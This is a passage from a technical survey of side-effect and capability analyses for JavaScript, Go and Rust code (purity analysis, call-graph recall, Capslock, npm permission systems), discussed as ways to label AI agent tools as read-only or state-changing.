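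The analysis produces a graph of states, in which each edge lists the variables and properties that the step read or wrote. The machine reduces strings to "some string", so a computed property name may match any property. This makes the analysis of `actions[request.action]` sound but imprecise.

### Tracing a write to its callers

For every call, the stack keeps a copy of the store as it was when the function started. The analysis uses these copies to tell old objects from new ones. Take a function that builds a summary with two helpers:

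```js
function summarize(notes) {
  var out = {};
  addCount(out, notes);
  return out;
}
function addCount(target, notes) { setCount(target, notes.length); }
function setCount(obj, n) { obj.count = n; }
```

When `setCount` writes to `obj.count`, the analysis looks up the object's address and works down the stack:

1. The store saved for `setCount` contains the address, so the object existed before the call and `setCount` is a procedure.
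2. The store saved for `addCount` contains it too, so `addCount` is also a procedure.
3. The store saved for `summarize` doesn't contain it, because `summarize` had not yet created the object. The write is invisible to the caller of `summarize`, and the search stops.

`summarize` is therefore not a procedure, for the same reason that `reversed` was pure in Java.

The analysis handles reads similarly, recording which functions read a location that existed before they started. If the program later writes to that location and the same function reads it again, the analysis classifies the function as an observer. A function that reads a global setting stays pure if the setting never changes.

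A function counts as a procedure if even one call to it has a side effect. If `function Point() { this.x = 0; }` is called with `new`, `this` is a new object and the write is harmless. In a plain call to `Point()`, `this` is the global object, so one forgotten `new` anywhere in the program makes `Point` a procedure.

### Freshness

The shared addresses cause false alarms. Suppose the program calls `summarize` twice and keeps the first summary. Both summaries come from the same `{}`, so they have the same address. At the start of the second call, the saved store already contains that address, so the analysis mistakes the new object for an old one and wrongly classifies `summarize` as a procedure.

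Nicolay and colleagues reduce this problem with a separate freshness analysis that doesn't use addresses. A local variable is fresh if it can refer only to objects that the current call created. The object may come directly from a `new` expression or a literal, from `this` in a constructor call, or from another fresh variable. The purity analysis ignores writes to the properties of a fresh object and assignments to a function's own local variables.

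This would classify `summarize` as pure if `summarize` set `out.count` itself. It doesn't help with the version above, because `setCount` writes through a parameter, and the analysis treats parameters, call results and values read from properties as not fresh. Pearce's JPure handles call results better because it records which methods return new objects.

### Results on ten programs

Nicolay and colleagues tested the 2017 version on ten benchmark programs. They ran the same machine twice on each program, once with exact values, as in a normal execution, and once with approximate ones. In the table, "changed nothing" means that the exact run classified the function as pure or as an observer. The times cover both stages of the approximate analysis.

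| Program | Lines | Functions that changed nothing | Of these, recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| controlflow-recursive | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3 | under 2 s |
| math-spectral-norm | 46 | 2 of 5 | 2 | under 2 s |
| tree-add | 157 | 3 of 5 | 3 | about 1 s |
| access-nbody | 165 | 7 of 11 | 7 | under 2 s |
| crypto-sha1 | 210 | 7 of 8 | 7 | under 2 s |
| bisort | 230 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 8 s |
| em3d | 242 | 9 of 12 | 3 | 12 s |
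| mst | 245 | 8 of 15 | 7 | 16 s |
| navier-stokes | 384 | 3 of 27 | 3 | 5 min 58 s |
| richards | 496 | 9 of 32 | 9 | 5 min 10 s |

In total, the analysis recognised 49 of the 56 functions that changed nothing. Six of the seven false alarms are in em3d, which keeps its objects in arrays and a linked list, where the freshness analysis can't track them. The analysis missed no effects, since it classified every function that changed existing memory in the exact run as a procedure.

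These are good results on very small programs. Nicolay and colleagues chose programs that don't use the language or its built-in functions in very complex ways, and they converted four of them from Java by hand. On those four, the analysis did about as well as jppa, JPure and ReImInfer, but translated Java code is unlikely to contain much of what makes JavaScript hard to analyze. The analysis is also slow. It needed over five minutes for 496 lines, longer than ReImInfer took for the largest Java library in its tests. For a similar but simpler analysis, the worst-case time grows with the eighth power of the program's size.

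The implementation also doesn't support asynchronous code, which tool servers use for almost everything. Nicolay and colleagues consider this a matter of extra work, because JavaScript starts an asynchronous task only when the call stack is empty, so such tasks don't disturb the search down the stack. For tool labels, however, the empty stack is a problem. Consider a tool that schedules a deletion and returns:

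```js
function getReport(name) {
  setTimeout(() => removeReport(name), 0);
  return reports[name];
}
```

When `removeReport` runs, `getReport` is no longer on the stack, so a search down the stack would not connect `getReport` with the deletion. An analysis for tools has to link the code that schedules a function to that function.

### How accurate JavaScript call graphs are

Analyses that can handle real packages usually build a call graph first, even though it will be incomplete. Researchers judge the graph by comparing it with the calls that occur when a program's tests run. Recall is the share of those calls that the graph contains. Precision is the share of the graph's edges that represent real calls. In effect analysis, low recall leads to missed effects, and low precision leads to false alarms.

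Chakraborty and colleagues studied why edges go missing from call graphs. They ran a call-graph builder from WALA, a widely used analysis framework, on ten versions of a small to-do application, most of them written with different web frameworks. At first, 24% of the missing edges were due to built-in functions that WALA did not model. Adding basic models raised average recall by five percentage points, to 76%. Of the edges still missing, 70% were due to computed property names and 10% to `new Function`.

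The researchers found no common pattern in the computed names that an analysis could handle specially. About 31% of the names came from loops over an object's properties, 28% from function parameters and 14% from joined strings. The next most common cause was `new Function` for React, and getters and setters for Vue. High recall could also come with low precision. On the React version, the builder found most of the real edges, but fewer than 5% of the edges in its graph were real by the same measure.

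Tool servers run on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser, and they depend on packages from npm, its package registry. Laursen and colleagues measured Jelly, an analyser from Aarhus University that reads a program together with all its dependencies, and found an average recall of 75.9% on 36 Node.js projects with usable tests.

Express, a popular library for web servers, shows how the edges get lost. In simplified form, it creates its methods in a loop:

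```js
for (const method of ["get", "post", "put"]) {
  app[method] = function (path, handler) { /* register the handler */ };
}
```

Another package then copies these methods to the object the programmer uses. An analysis that skips computed names finds no target for `app.get("/", handler)`, although calls like this are common in Express programs.

### Recording facts in partial runs

The loop in Express does the same thing in every run, so running it once shows what it does. Laursen and colleagues based a method called approximate interpretation on this observation. Before the static analysis starts, the method loads the program's modules and then calls each function it discovers that has not yet run. The right arguments are unknown, so it passes a placeholder object. Calling the placeholder only returns the placeholder, which lets execution continue. Stand-ins replace the Node.js functions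 that affect files, the network or other processes.

During these runs, the method records each write through a computed name as a triple of object, property name and value. It identifies objects and functions by the place in the source code that creates them. For Express, one triple records that the `get` property of `app` holds the function from inside the loop. The static analysis adds this as a fact and can then resolve `app.get`. Keeping the three parts together makes the analysis more precise, because with property names alone it would have to include every combination of name, object and function at that line.

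With these facts, Jelly's average recall rose from 75.9% to 88.1%, and precision hardly fell. The table gives six of the projects, with averages over all 36:

| Project | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| connect | 40.1% | 98.0% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| body-parser | 51.0% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 80.3% |
| express | 71.9% | 99.3% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| supertest | 44.6% | 87.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
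| sharedb | 61.9% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| kraken-js | 37.1% | 41.6% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Average of 36 | 75.9% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 87.9% |

The partial runs took 4.5 seconds per program on average. They reached only 60% of the functions, partly because a placeholder may not lead execution into the right branch. Recall was at least 99% in 13 of the 36 projects but below 80% in eight. In kraken-js and similar cases, computed module names sometimes hid entire modules. Laursen and colleagues expect that recording the names of loaded modules would help there too.

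An average recall of 88% is still low for a read-only label, because a write often lies several calls below the tool. If a single chain of five calls leads to a deletion, and each edge independently has a 12% chance of being missing, the graph contains the whole chain only 53% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real edges don't go missing independently and there may be more than one chain.

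Another of their measurements is a better guide, because checking whether code can reach a known vulnerability is much like checking whether it can reach a deletion. The dependencies of the 36 projects contained 447 known vulnerabilities. Jelly found 52 of them reachable without the recorded facts and 55 with them, only three more, although the number of reachable functions grew by 26%. We can't tell how many reachable vulnerabilities the improved graph still misses.

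While approximate interpretation makes an unsound analysis less unsound, *Accelerating JavaScript Static Analysis via Dynamic Shortcuts* (Park, Youn and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to speed up an analysis without making it unsound. During static analysis, the system runs parts of the program in a real JavaScript engine, replacing each unknown value with a sealed one that code may pass around but not inspect. For instance, the engine can evaluate `obj["p" + 1]` even if the property holds a sealed value, because finding the property doesn't require inspecting the value. When the code needs the value itself, the engine stops and static analysis resumes from that point.

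This made the analyser SAFE 7.81 times faster on average across 269 tests of Lodash, a popular utility library. When the engine replaced hand-written models of 22 built-in functions, SAFE also failed to confirm 12.31% fewer assertions. Even so, Laursen and colleagues describe SAFE and other analysers that aim for soundness as unable to handle real-world programs.

Machine learning can also help fill gaps in a call graph. In *Call Me Maybe*, Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues (2025) found that CodeQL, a popular analysis tool from GitHub, left 60% of call sites in 50 npm libraries without a target. They trained a neural network on a graph of each program's code to rank the possible targets. The network ranked the right function first in 42% of cases and among the top five in 72%. An effect analysis could add all five candidates to the call graph, but this would cause more false alarms and still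 miss the right target in more than a quarter of cases.

*An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph Analysis in Python and JavaScript* (2024) found that language models performed worse than Jelly on small test programs. The models compared best with Jelly on computed property names, where Mistral's mistral-large was competitive. Models have improved so much since then that this ranking may no longer hold.

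Knowing where call graph edges are likely to be missing would help, even if nobody can find them all. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) added warnings to three Java analysers at the places where the analysers stop analysing. These flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness in programs the researchers had not used to develop the warnings. Similar warnings could show where a JavaScript analyser should return "unknown".

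### Bundlers

Many JavaScript developers use a simple purity analysis every day without thinking of it as one. A bundler, such as Rollup or webpack, combines an application's modules into a few files for the browser. To keep those files small, it leaves out code that the application doesn't use, a step known as tree shaking. This is safe only if running the code would have had no effect. Suppose an application imports only `formatDate` from this module:

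```js
export function formatDate(d) { return d.toISOString(); }
export function parseDate(s) { return new Date(s); }
export const zones = loadZones();
Array.prototype.last = function () { return this[this.length - 1]; };
```

The bundler can drop `parseDate`, because declaring a function changes nothing. It has to keep the last line, which changes an object that the whole program shares. Whether it can drop `zones` depends on `loadZones`, which runs as soon as the module loads.

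Rollup looks inside `loadZones` if it can find the function's code, even in another module, and checks for effects such as changes to outside variables. It also treats a list of built-in functions as harmless. If it can't determine which function a call reaches, it assumes an effect and keeps the call. Webpack leaves most of this work to a minifier, a program that shortens the finished code and usually examines it less deeply than Rollup does. Since version 5, webpack also recognises some modules that contain only harmless statements.

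It is sensible for a bundler to assume that an unknown call has side effects, because removing a needed call can break the application, while keeping an unneeded one only makes the file larger. But bundlers still make unsound exceptions. By default, Rollup keeps a property read if it can detect that the read runs a getter, but it ignores possible getters on objects passed to a function as parameters. A stricter setting treats every property read as a possible side effect, which makes the bundle larger.

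Libraries often call functions while they load, for example to create a component or to build a class in the style of older JavaScript. A bundler that keeps all the calls it can't resolve would therefore keep a lot of unused code. Library authors can help in two ways. They can put `"sideEffects": false` in the package's `package.json` file, which tells bundlers that they may skip any module whose exports nobody uses. Authors can also list the exceptions, such as stylesheets. For a single call, they can add a comment:

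```js
export const zones = /*#__PURE__*/ loadZones();
```

The bundler may now remove the call if nothing uses its result. Compilers such as Babel add many of these comments automatically.

The flag lets the bundler skip more code than the comment does, because the bundler can drop a module without analysing its statements, along with any dependencies that only that module needs. Without the flag, it has to preserve whatever those modules do when they load. The bundler doesn't check the author's claim in either case. If the flag is set on a package that adds missing features to the browser as it loads, the bundler may remove the code that adds them. GCC treats a wrong `pure` attribute in a header file in much the same way.

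The `sideEffects` flag describes what happens when a module loads, not what its functions do later, so an operator can't use it to label tools even if every author sets it correctly. A package that only deletes folders can truthfully carry `"sideEffects": false`, since importing it deletes nothing. A newer comment, `/*#__NO_SIDE_EFFECTS__*/`, is closer to what an operator needs because it describes calls to a function. An author places it before the function's declaration to state that bundlers may drop any call whose result goes unused. Like `readOnlyHint`, it is an unverified claim by the author, and the functions that carry it mostly build objects in memory.

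## File, network and database effects in Node.js programs

The purity analyses for JavaScript described so far cover only effects on memory. *Enabling Additional Parallelism in Asynchronous JavaScript Applications* (Arteca, Tip and Schäfer, 2021) also covers effects on files and the network. Its mod/ref analysis treats parts of the outside world as extra variables that a statement may read or write.

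Their aim was to make programs faster. JavaScript code waits for a file or a server with the keyword `await`:

```js
const config = await fs.readFile("config.json");
const notes = await fs.readFile("notes.json");
```

The second read starts only after the first has finished, although the operating system could handle both at once. Their tool, ReSynchronizer, splits each `await` into a start and a wait, then moves the start as early as possible and the wait as late as possible:

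```js
const t1 = fs.readFile("config.json");
const t2 = fs.readFile("notes.json");
const config = await t1;
const notes = await t2;
```

Here `t1` and `t2` hold promises, objects that stand for results that may not have arrived yet. The change is safe only if neither operation writes anything that the other reads or writes.

### Read and write sets for the outside world

For each statement s, the analysis computes the sets MOD(s) and REF(s), which contain access paths. An access path describes a location by the steps the code takes to reach it. For example, `notes.length` refers to a property of a variable, and `require(fs-extra).readFile` refers to a function from the npm package `fs-extra`. If the code computes a property name at run time, the analysis assumes that the statement may touch every property of that object. Many practical analyses would skip the access instead.

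Two further members, `__FILE_SYSTEM__` and `__NETWORK__`, don't correspond to any variable in the program. Hand-written lists of function names serve as the library models:

| Call | Effect in the analysis |
|---|---|
| File functions whose names start with `write`, `append` or `output`; also `unlink`, `remove`, `rename`, `move`, `copy`, `mkdir`, `rmdir`, `rimraf` and `process.chdir` | writes `__FILE_SYSTEM__` |
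| Network functions `start`, `stop`, `launch`, `write`, `load` and `goto` | writes `__NETWORK__` |
| Any other operation on files or the network | reads the matching variable |
| `eval`, `exec`, `spawn`, `fork`, `run`, `setTimeout` | may read and write everything |

Most functions in the last row can run arbitrary code. `setTimeout` is included because moving an `await` past it changed what some programs did in the researchers' experiments. Including it would also catch the deletion that the earlier `getReport` schedules.

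Arteca and colleagues treat all files as one variable because programs often compute file names at run time. A write to any file therefore conflicts with a read of any other, but two file reads never conflict.

Effects pass through calls at any depth, much as in the GMOD equations. The implementation is about 1,600 lines in CodeQL's query language, and CodeQL supplies the call graph.

Two neighbouring statements s₁ and s₂ are independent if

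MOD(s₁) ∩ MOD(s₂) = ∅

MOD(s₁) ∩ REF(s₂) = ∅

REF(s₁) ∩ MOD(s₂) = ∅

ReSynchronizer may swap two statements if they also belong to the same block and neither controls the flow of execution, as `return` does. It moves a statement past its neighbours one at a time and stops at the first one it can't swap.

### A file read, a file write and an unknown package

Suppose a program reads a report, records who asked for it, and sends that person an email:

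```js
const report = await fs.readFile("report.txt");
await fs.writeFile("access.log", user);
await mailer.send(user);
```

Here `fs` is `fs-extra`, and `mailer` is a package that appears on none of the lists and whose code the analysis doesn't have. Leaving out the access paths that only name functions, the sets are:

| Statement | MOD | REF |
|---|---|---|
| `readFile` | report | `__FILE_SYSTEM__` |
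| `writeFile` | `__FILE_SYSTEM__` | user |
| `send` | none | user |

The analysis treats the read and the write as conflicting because `__FILE_SYSTEM__` is in the read's REF set and the write's MOD set. They use different files, so the conflict isn't real, and its only effect is that the program waits longer than it has to.

The email conflicts with neither. Arteca and colleagues state no special rule for unmodelled packages, and their general rules find no effect in a function whose body is missing. ReSynchronizer would leave `send` where it is, because it moves only an `await` that reaches a known file or network package. But the rules allow it to move the wait for the write past the email:

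```js
const t = fs.writeFile("access.log", user);
await mailer.send(user);
await t;
```

If `send` attaches the log to the email, the recipient may now get a copy without the new entry. Treating unknown packages like `eval` would prevent this, but then no statement could move past a call to an unknown package. Node.js programs call packages constantly, so the tool would find far fewer reorderings.

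### Results on 20 applications

Arteca and colleagues searched 85,000 JavaScript projects for code that awaits file or network operations, which left 1,200 candidates after filtering. They picked from these at random until they had 20 that they could build and that had at least 15 passing tests. Fifteen of the 20 gave them file operations to reorder and five gave them network operations. The table shows six, with the average speed-up for tests that ran reordered code:

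| Project | Lines | File or network awaits | Reordered | Tests affected | Speed-up | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kactus (version control for designs) | 134,000 | 1,201 | 72 | 172 of 799 | 7.2% | 121 s |
| bit (shares software components) | 50,000 | 2,144 | 116 | 8 of 405 | 4.6% | 204 s |
| gatsby (web framework) | 81,000 | 821 | 103 | 43 of 2,708 | 8.7% | 30 s |
| jamserve (audio library server) | 33,000 | 1,067 | 59 | 272 of 3,883 | 0.99% | 62 s |
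| sapper (web framework) | 7,900 | 43 | 35 | 4 of 151 | 53.6% | 26 s |
| enquirer (command-line prompts) | 5,800 | 15 | 1 | 71 of 175 | 4.2% | 27 s |

Across all 20 projects, the tool reordered 628 of 8,838 such awaits, or 7%. The average speed-up was 8.1%, and it was larger on slower networks. When the researchers added 200 milliseconds to the relevant network calls, the speed-up for enquirer rose to 35.0%. The longest analysis took 204 seconds, for bit, whereas Nicolay and colleagues' abstract machine took longer on far smaller programs. The line counts exclude the packages that the projects import.

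No test failed because of a reordering. About 1,000 tests ran reordered code, but they were unevenly spread. In bit, only eight tests ran any of the 116 reordered awaits, so most of them may never have run. The researchers didn't check every reordering by hand, so the number of wrong ones is unknown.

*Automatic Migration from Synchronous to Asynchronous JavaScript APIs* (Gokhale, Turcotte and Tip, 2021) describes a related tool that converts blocking calls to asynchronous ones. Of 256 conversions, 12 (5%) changed what the program did, mostly because of gaps in the call graph. This rate doesn't carry over directly to ReSynchronizer, which changes programs in a different way, but ReSynchronizer also depends on a call graph with missing edges.

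Arteca and colleagues ask programmers to review each change and run the tests because the analysis can miss conflicts in several ways. Besides the missing edges, CodeQL cuts off access paths after ten steps, and the analysis treats two names for the same object as different locations unless the second name is a parameter. Review is practical because each suggestion moves a few lines within one function, and the programmer often knows whether their order matters. The researchers also considered a version that would prompt the programmer about a blocking statement when it can't prove the statement harmless. A tool classifier could use similar prompts for calls it can't resolve.

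### From reordering to read-only labels

Reordering requires knowing whether two effects collide, but a read-only label requires knowing whether there is any external write at all. For a tool f, the test becomes

MOD(f) ∩ {`__FILE_SYSTEM__`, `__NETWORK__`} = ∅

The write sets, their propagation through calls and the cautious treatment of `eval` carry over, but the REF sets are no longer necessary. All files share one variable, which is enough for the basic label because a write to any file makes a tool state-changing. However, this means the analysis can't exempt a write to `access.log` without also exempting a write to `report.txt`. Giving each file name that appears literally in the code its own variable would partly solve this.

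The lists of functions need more work. Some entries are too strict for labels, such as `process.chdir`, which changes only the current directory of the running process. More seriously, every unlisted file or network operation counts as a read. The published list omits `fs.truncate`, which can erase a file's contents, and `https.request`, which can send a server a request to delete a record. Listing the known reads and counting everything else as a write would be safer for labels.

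A missed effect is also more likely to cause an error when labelling agent tools than when reordering operations. If the analysis overlooks a write, reordering goes wrong only if it moves an operation past that write, the two touch the same resource and their order matters. In the example, starting the email before reading the report would probably do no harm, even though the analysis misses the email's effect. But an agent tool that contains `mailer.send` gets the wrong label regardless of the surrounding code. The absence of test failures in the 20 applications is therefore weak evidence about how many writes the analysis overlooks.

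A wrong read-only label is also harder to notice. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent system for research groups that runs tools in parallel by default, except for eleven flagged to run one at a time. The paper defends this default by arguing that if a tool that writes lacks the flag, the next integration test will show a duplicate write or lost update. But a state-changing tool labeled read-only still works as its developer intended, except that it doesn't ask the user first, so an ordinary test won't reveal the mistake.

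A false alarm only adds some waiting time in reordering, but in labeling it means another prompt. For example, a lookup that uses `setTimeout` to retry after a network error would be labeled state-changing, even though Arteca and colleagues say that calls to `eval` and `setTimeout` often don't actually conflict with the awaits around them.

Some agent systems use one set of declarations for both purposes. Kovalenko and Redchych give each tool a footprint, a list of the resources it reads and writes. In their office example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning all events. An argument whose value isn't known also becomes a wildcard. One program uses the footprints to check that an agent read an event before changing it, and another uses them to find redundant reads and calls that can run together. These footprints are much more specific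 than `__FILE_SYSTEM__`, but developers declare them by hand, so their reliability depends on the developer.

*CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, relies on the fact that every conflict involves a write, so an agent that never writes needs no coordination. The system doesn't accept the `bash` shell as a tool because it keeps no record of what a command reads or writes. Instead, a separate agent with read-only access to the target system turns commands into narrower tools with declared read and write sets.

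### Databases

Arteca and colleagues didn't model databases, but they expect their method to work for database calls, since splitting an `await` is the same whatever the program is waiting for. Labeling database functions as reads or writes is a further problem. One function, such as `db.query`, often runs both `SELECT` and `UPDATE` statements, so you can't tell from its name whether a call writes.

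GitHub's *Module Concepts* lists separate classes for reading and writing files in CodeQL's current JavaScript library, filled in by models of individual packages, but a single class for database access. According to GitHub's *Class DatabaseAccess*, an analysis can use that class to find the query and the places where its result may go. A tool classifier could then inspect the query's text and assume a write when it can't determine the text. Even a query that starts with `SELECT` may call a stored function that changes a table, so the classifier would also need to know which functions do this.

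Object-relational mappers, libraries that represent table rows as objects, usually have separate methods for finding and saving records, which makes it easier to tell reads from writes. In *Reformulator*, Turcotte, Aldrich and Tip looked at programs that fetch a list with one query and then run another query for each item. They found 44 such pairs of queries and combined all of them without changing what the programs did, making the code up to 7.67 times faster. This shows that a tool can reliably transform some database code, but it doesn't measure how well an analysis finds writes, because these queries fetch data.

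### Capabilities of npm packages

Security researchers have modelled the external effects of npm packages on a larger scale, mainly to stop malicious updates. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines permissions for the network, the file system and other processes, and a fourth permission, "all", for constructs such as `eval`. A package must have every permission that its dependencies have, so its list also covers the code it calls. Many packages only do simple computations and need no permissions. The researchers estimate that their design could protect 31.9% of npm packages, and that 52% of a year's updates in 120 popular packages and applications were to such packages.

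A tool classifier could use such a list to skip harmless packages. However, the permission system lets a caller pass a package a function or object that the package couldn't import itself. A sorting package with no permissions can still delete files if the caller gives it a comparison function that does so. The analysis therefore has to follow any function the caller passes, even if it skips the package's own code.

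*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) uses seven capabilities: files, network, subprocesses, system information, cryptography, native code and code evaluation. Its prototype infers them by searching each package's source for imports of Node.js's built-in modules and for the words `fetch`, `eval` and `process`. A word in a string can trigger a false match, and the search can miss a module that the program loads under a computed name. Across 143 applications and test programs, the prototype found an average of 64 capabilities among 78 dependencies. NodeShield then allows only the inferred capabilities while the program runs, so if the search missed a capability, NodeShield blocks the call that needs it rather than letting a write go unnoticed.

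The system could have prevented 66 of 67 known attacks, some only if a developer had first reviewed and restricted a package's capabilities. On 24 harmless applications, it wrongly reported 18 violations, all concerning imports between packages rather than missing capabilities. That is encouraging for such a simple search, but the runs covered only 15% of the lines of code on average.

The attack that got through was a malicious update to the package `node-ipc`, whose earlier version already used files and the network. The same limit affects read-only labels. Both permission systems treat reading and writing a file as one capability, and fetching a web page and posting to it as another, so a tool that lists notes and one that deletes them would have identical entries.

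## Reachable library effects in Go packages and Rust tool servers

A program can change a file or send a message only through the operating system, and most code gets there by calling library functions such as `os.remove`. This allows a simpler analysis than most of the earlier ones. Someone marks each library function that touches the outside world with the kind of effect it has. The analysis then builds a call graph and reports which marks each tool can reach. For a function f, the reported effects are

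E(f) = mark(f), if f has a mark

E(f) = ⋃ E(g), over all functions g that f may call, if it has none

A mark is a very short library model used in place of the function's code, so the search stops at that function. The rest of the analysis is Cooper and Kennedy's method for global variables, applied to kinds of effect instead of variables. It takes linear time once the call graph exists. The analysis lists capabilities for each function, so two tools in the same file can get different results, whereas NodeShield's word search produces one list for the whole package.

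The analysis does not mark assignments to objects, so it passes `add_total` and flags `remove_report`, as an operator would want. However, it misses a change to `user.email` if the web framework saves the object after the tool returns, because the tool's calls never reach the database.

### Capslock's classes and call graph

Google's *capslock* (2025) describes a command-line program that applies this method to packages written in Go, a typed language common in cloud software. Capslock is meant to show developers what the packages they depend on could do, so that a date formatter with network access stands out. It calls each kind of effect a capability. In May 2024 Google listed these classes:

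| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `FILES` | reading, writing, creating and deleting files; changing their permissions or owner |
| `NETWORK` | connecting to other machines, listening for connections |
| `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` | reading environment variables and details of the process |
| `MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE` | changing environment variables, the working directory or signal handlers |
| `RUNTIME` | reading or changing Go's own runtime, such as its garbage collector |
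| `OPERATING_SYSTEM` | anything else in Go's `os` package |
| `SYSTEM_CALLS` | calling the operating system directly |
| `EXEC` | running other programs |
| `REFLECT`, `UNSAFE_POINTER`, `CGO`, `ARBITRARY_EXECUTION`, `UNANALYZED` | code that Capslock can't fully follow |

Capslock assigns classes to whole packages first and then overrides them for single functions. For example, everything in `os` defaults to `OPERATING_SYSTEM`, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, gets `FILES`. If Google's developers overlook a function in `os`, Capslock still reports it under the broad class. In the lists that Arteca and colleagues used for Node.js, an unlisted file operation counts as a read, which is a less cautious default.

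According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the Go version builds its call graph with Variable Type Analysis. A Go variable may have an interface type, which lists the methods a value must have without specifying the value's concrete type. If `store` is such a variable, the crudest call graph would have an edge from the call `store.Touch(key)` to the `Touch` method of every type that implements the interface. Variable Type Analysis instead links two variables wherever the code assigns one to the other or passes one as an argument, finds where the program creates values of concrete types, and propagates those types along the links. The call then gets edges only to the `Touch` methods of types that reach `store`.

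### Reflection, unsafe pointers and C

The typical soundy analysis silently skips code it can't follow. Capslock reports most such code under a class of its own, so that a reviewer at least learns where the trail ends:

- **Reflection.** Go's `reflect` package lets a program inspect values and call functions that it picks at run time. Most uses only read the fields of a value. Capslock can show that some uses add no capability, and it reports the others as `REFLECT`.
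- **Unsafe pointers.** Code can use these to overwrite a function pointer and so make the program do anything. Capslock reports any use of them.
- **Assembly and C.** Capslock reads neither. A call into C gets the class `CGO`, and a call into assembly gets `ARBITRARY_EXECUTION`. So does a call to a function that the code reaches through `go:linkname`, a directive that ties a name to code elsewhere.
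- **Limits of Capslock itself.** The class `UNANALYZED` covers these. Google's *Using Capslock* describes an optional flag that expands such functions and lists what they might do, at the risk of spurious results.

For an operator, each of these classes means "unknown" and gives a reason. Google's *Caveats* also names a feature that Capslock ignores without warning. If two threads change the same interface variable at once, they can corrupt it, and the program may then call any function. Livshits and colleagues asked for this sort of disclosure.

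The gaps may be larger in practice than this list suggests. In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) compared Capslock with their own system, which records a running program's system calls and works out which package made each one. In tests on Kubernetes and four other large Go projects, 653 packages ran, but Capslock's analysis covered only 288 of them. Cesarano and colleagues say that the programs typically reached the others through reflection or by loading plugins. The share Capslock missed is surprisingly large for a typed language, and part of it may come from differences in how the two systems list packages. An operator who treats `REFLECT` as state-changing would still get a warning where Capslock can no longer trace the calls. But the researchers also inspected a sample by hand and found that Capslock occasionally missed a capability that the package plainly used at run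 time.

Capslock's advantage is that it can also analyze code that doesn't run. It covered another 1,056 packages that the programs import but the test workloads never exercised. A read-only label has to hold for those packages too.

### False alarms

Google's *Caveats* describes two sources of false alarms but gives no rate for either. One is a branch that isn't taken, as in `get_settings`. The other is that Variable Type Analysis merges callers, keeping one set of types for a shared helper's parameter no matter which tool calls the helper.

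Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are common. Google's *Examples* shows the result of running Capslock on its own code. Capslock reads source code and prints a report, but the result lists seven classes, including `EXEC`, `FILES` and `UNSAFE_POINTER`. Each class comes with a sample chain of calls, so a reader can check it quickly. The `EXEC` chain runs through five calls to the point where a Go library starts another program to load the packages.

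The same page analyses a short piece of malicious code that posts the machine's environment variables to a server and runs the reply as a shell command. `FILES` is on the list although the code itself opens no file, presumably because one of the libraries it calls does. If that library is the HTTP library, a weather lookup that uses it would get `FILES` as well.

git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a program built on Capslock that warns when code gains a capability, advises most projects to ignore the "noisy" classes `FILES`, `NETWORK`, `REFLECT` and `RUNTIME`. An operator who labels tools can't follow this advice, because files and the network are where most tools make their changes. Watching only `EXEC` would leave fewer warnings, though not few. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, report that 9% of Go packages have a dependency, direct or indirect, that uses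 Go's package for running other programs.

### One class for reading and writing

Capslock's `FILES` capability covers the ability to "read or modify the file system", and `NETWORK` covers sending as well as fetching, so neither separates read-only access from access that can change state. The permission systems for npm have the same limit. Capslock does separate reading from modifying for system state, but this helps little because environment variables and the working directory belong mostly to the process itself.

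An operator can therefore use Capslock to find tools that reach none of the worrying classes, such as a unit converter, and label those read-only. Capslock can't show which of the remaining tools are read-only, and these include nearly every tool that looks something up.

The comparison with GoLeash gives an idea of how much Capslock's broad classes miss. Cesarano and colleagues modified one package at a time, adding code that sends system details to a remote server. They counted the change as detected if the added code needed a capability that the package didn't already have. Among the 288 packages that both systems covered, Capslock detected 176 insertions and GoLeash 284. Cesarano and colleagues attribute the difference to Capslock's coarser classes. GoLeash has separate classes for reading, writing, creating and deleting files. These figures concern attacks rather than read-only labels,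 but a tool's Capslock report would also stay the same if an update made the tool start deleting the files it reads. Such updates are not counted in McClintock and Dethridge's finding that less than 2% of version updates add a capability.

The method does not require such broad classes. Capslock accepts a custom list of marks, so an operator could mark `os.ReadFile`, `os.ReadDir` and `os.Open` as reads, and `os.WriteFile`, `os.Create` and `os.Remove` as writes. `os.OpenFile` is harder to classify because its second argument decides whether the program may write, so the safe choice is to mark it as a write. This works only because the search stops at a marked function. `os.Open` calls `os.OpenFile`, so a search that continued past the mark would classify every file read as a write. Newer versions of Capslock have some narrower classes, such as `MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE/ENV` for environment variables,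 so the current file class may also be narrower than the one described in 2024.

Making such a list for a whole standard library takes a lot of work. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes the Rust Foundation's attempt to automate it for cargo-capslock, an experimental version of Capslock for Rust. The developers ran the test suites of the Rust compiler and standard library and recorded the system calls that each function made. The resulting list doesn't show whether an `ioctl` system call changes a device's settings or only checks whether the output goes to a terminal. Harvey expects that people will have to review the functions in Rust's standard libraries by hand before the tool is ready for production.

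### Effects in Rust packages

Rust's type system controls which references can change an object, so an analysis of external effects can leave tracking changes to memory to the compiler. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) uses this in Cargo Scan, a tool for reviewing crates (Rust packages). Cargo Scan marks unsafe code, calls to other languages, and every call into certain standard library modules, such as `std::fs` for files and `std::net` for the network. It then uses a call graph to mark their callers.

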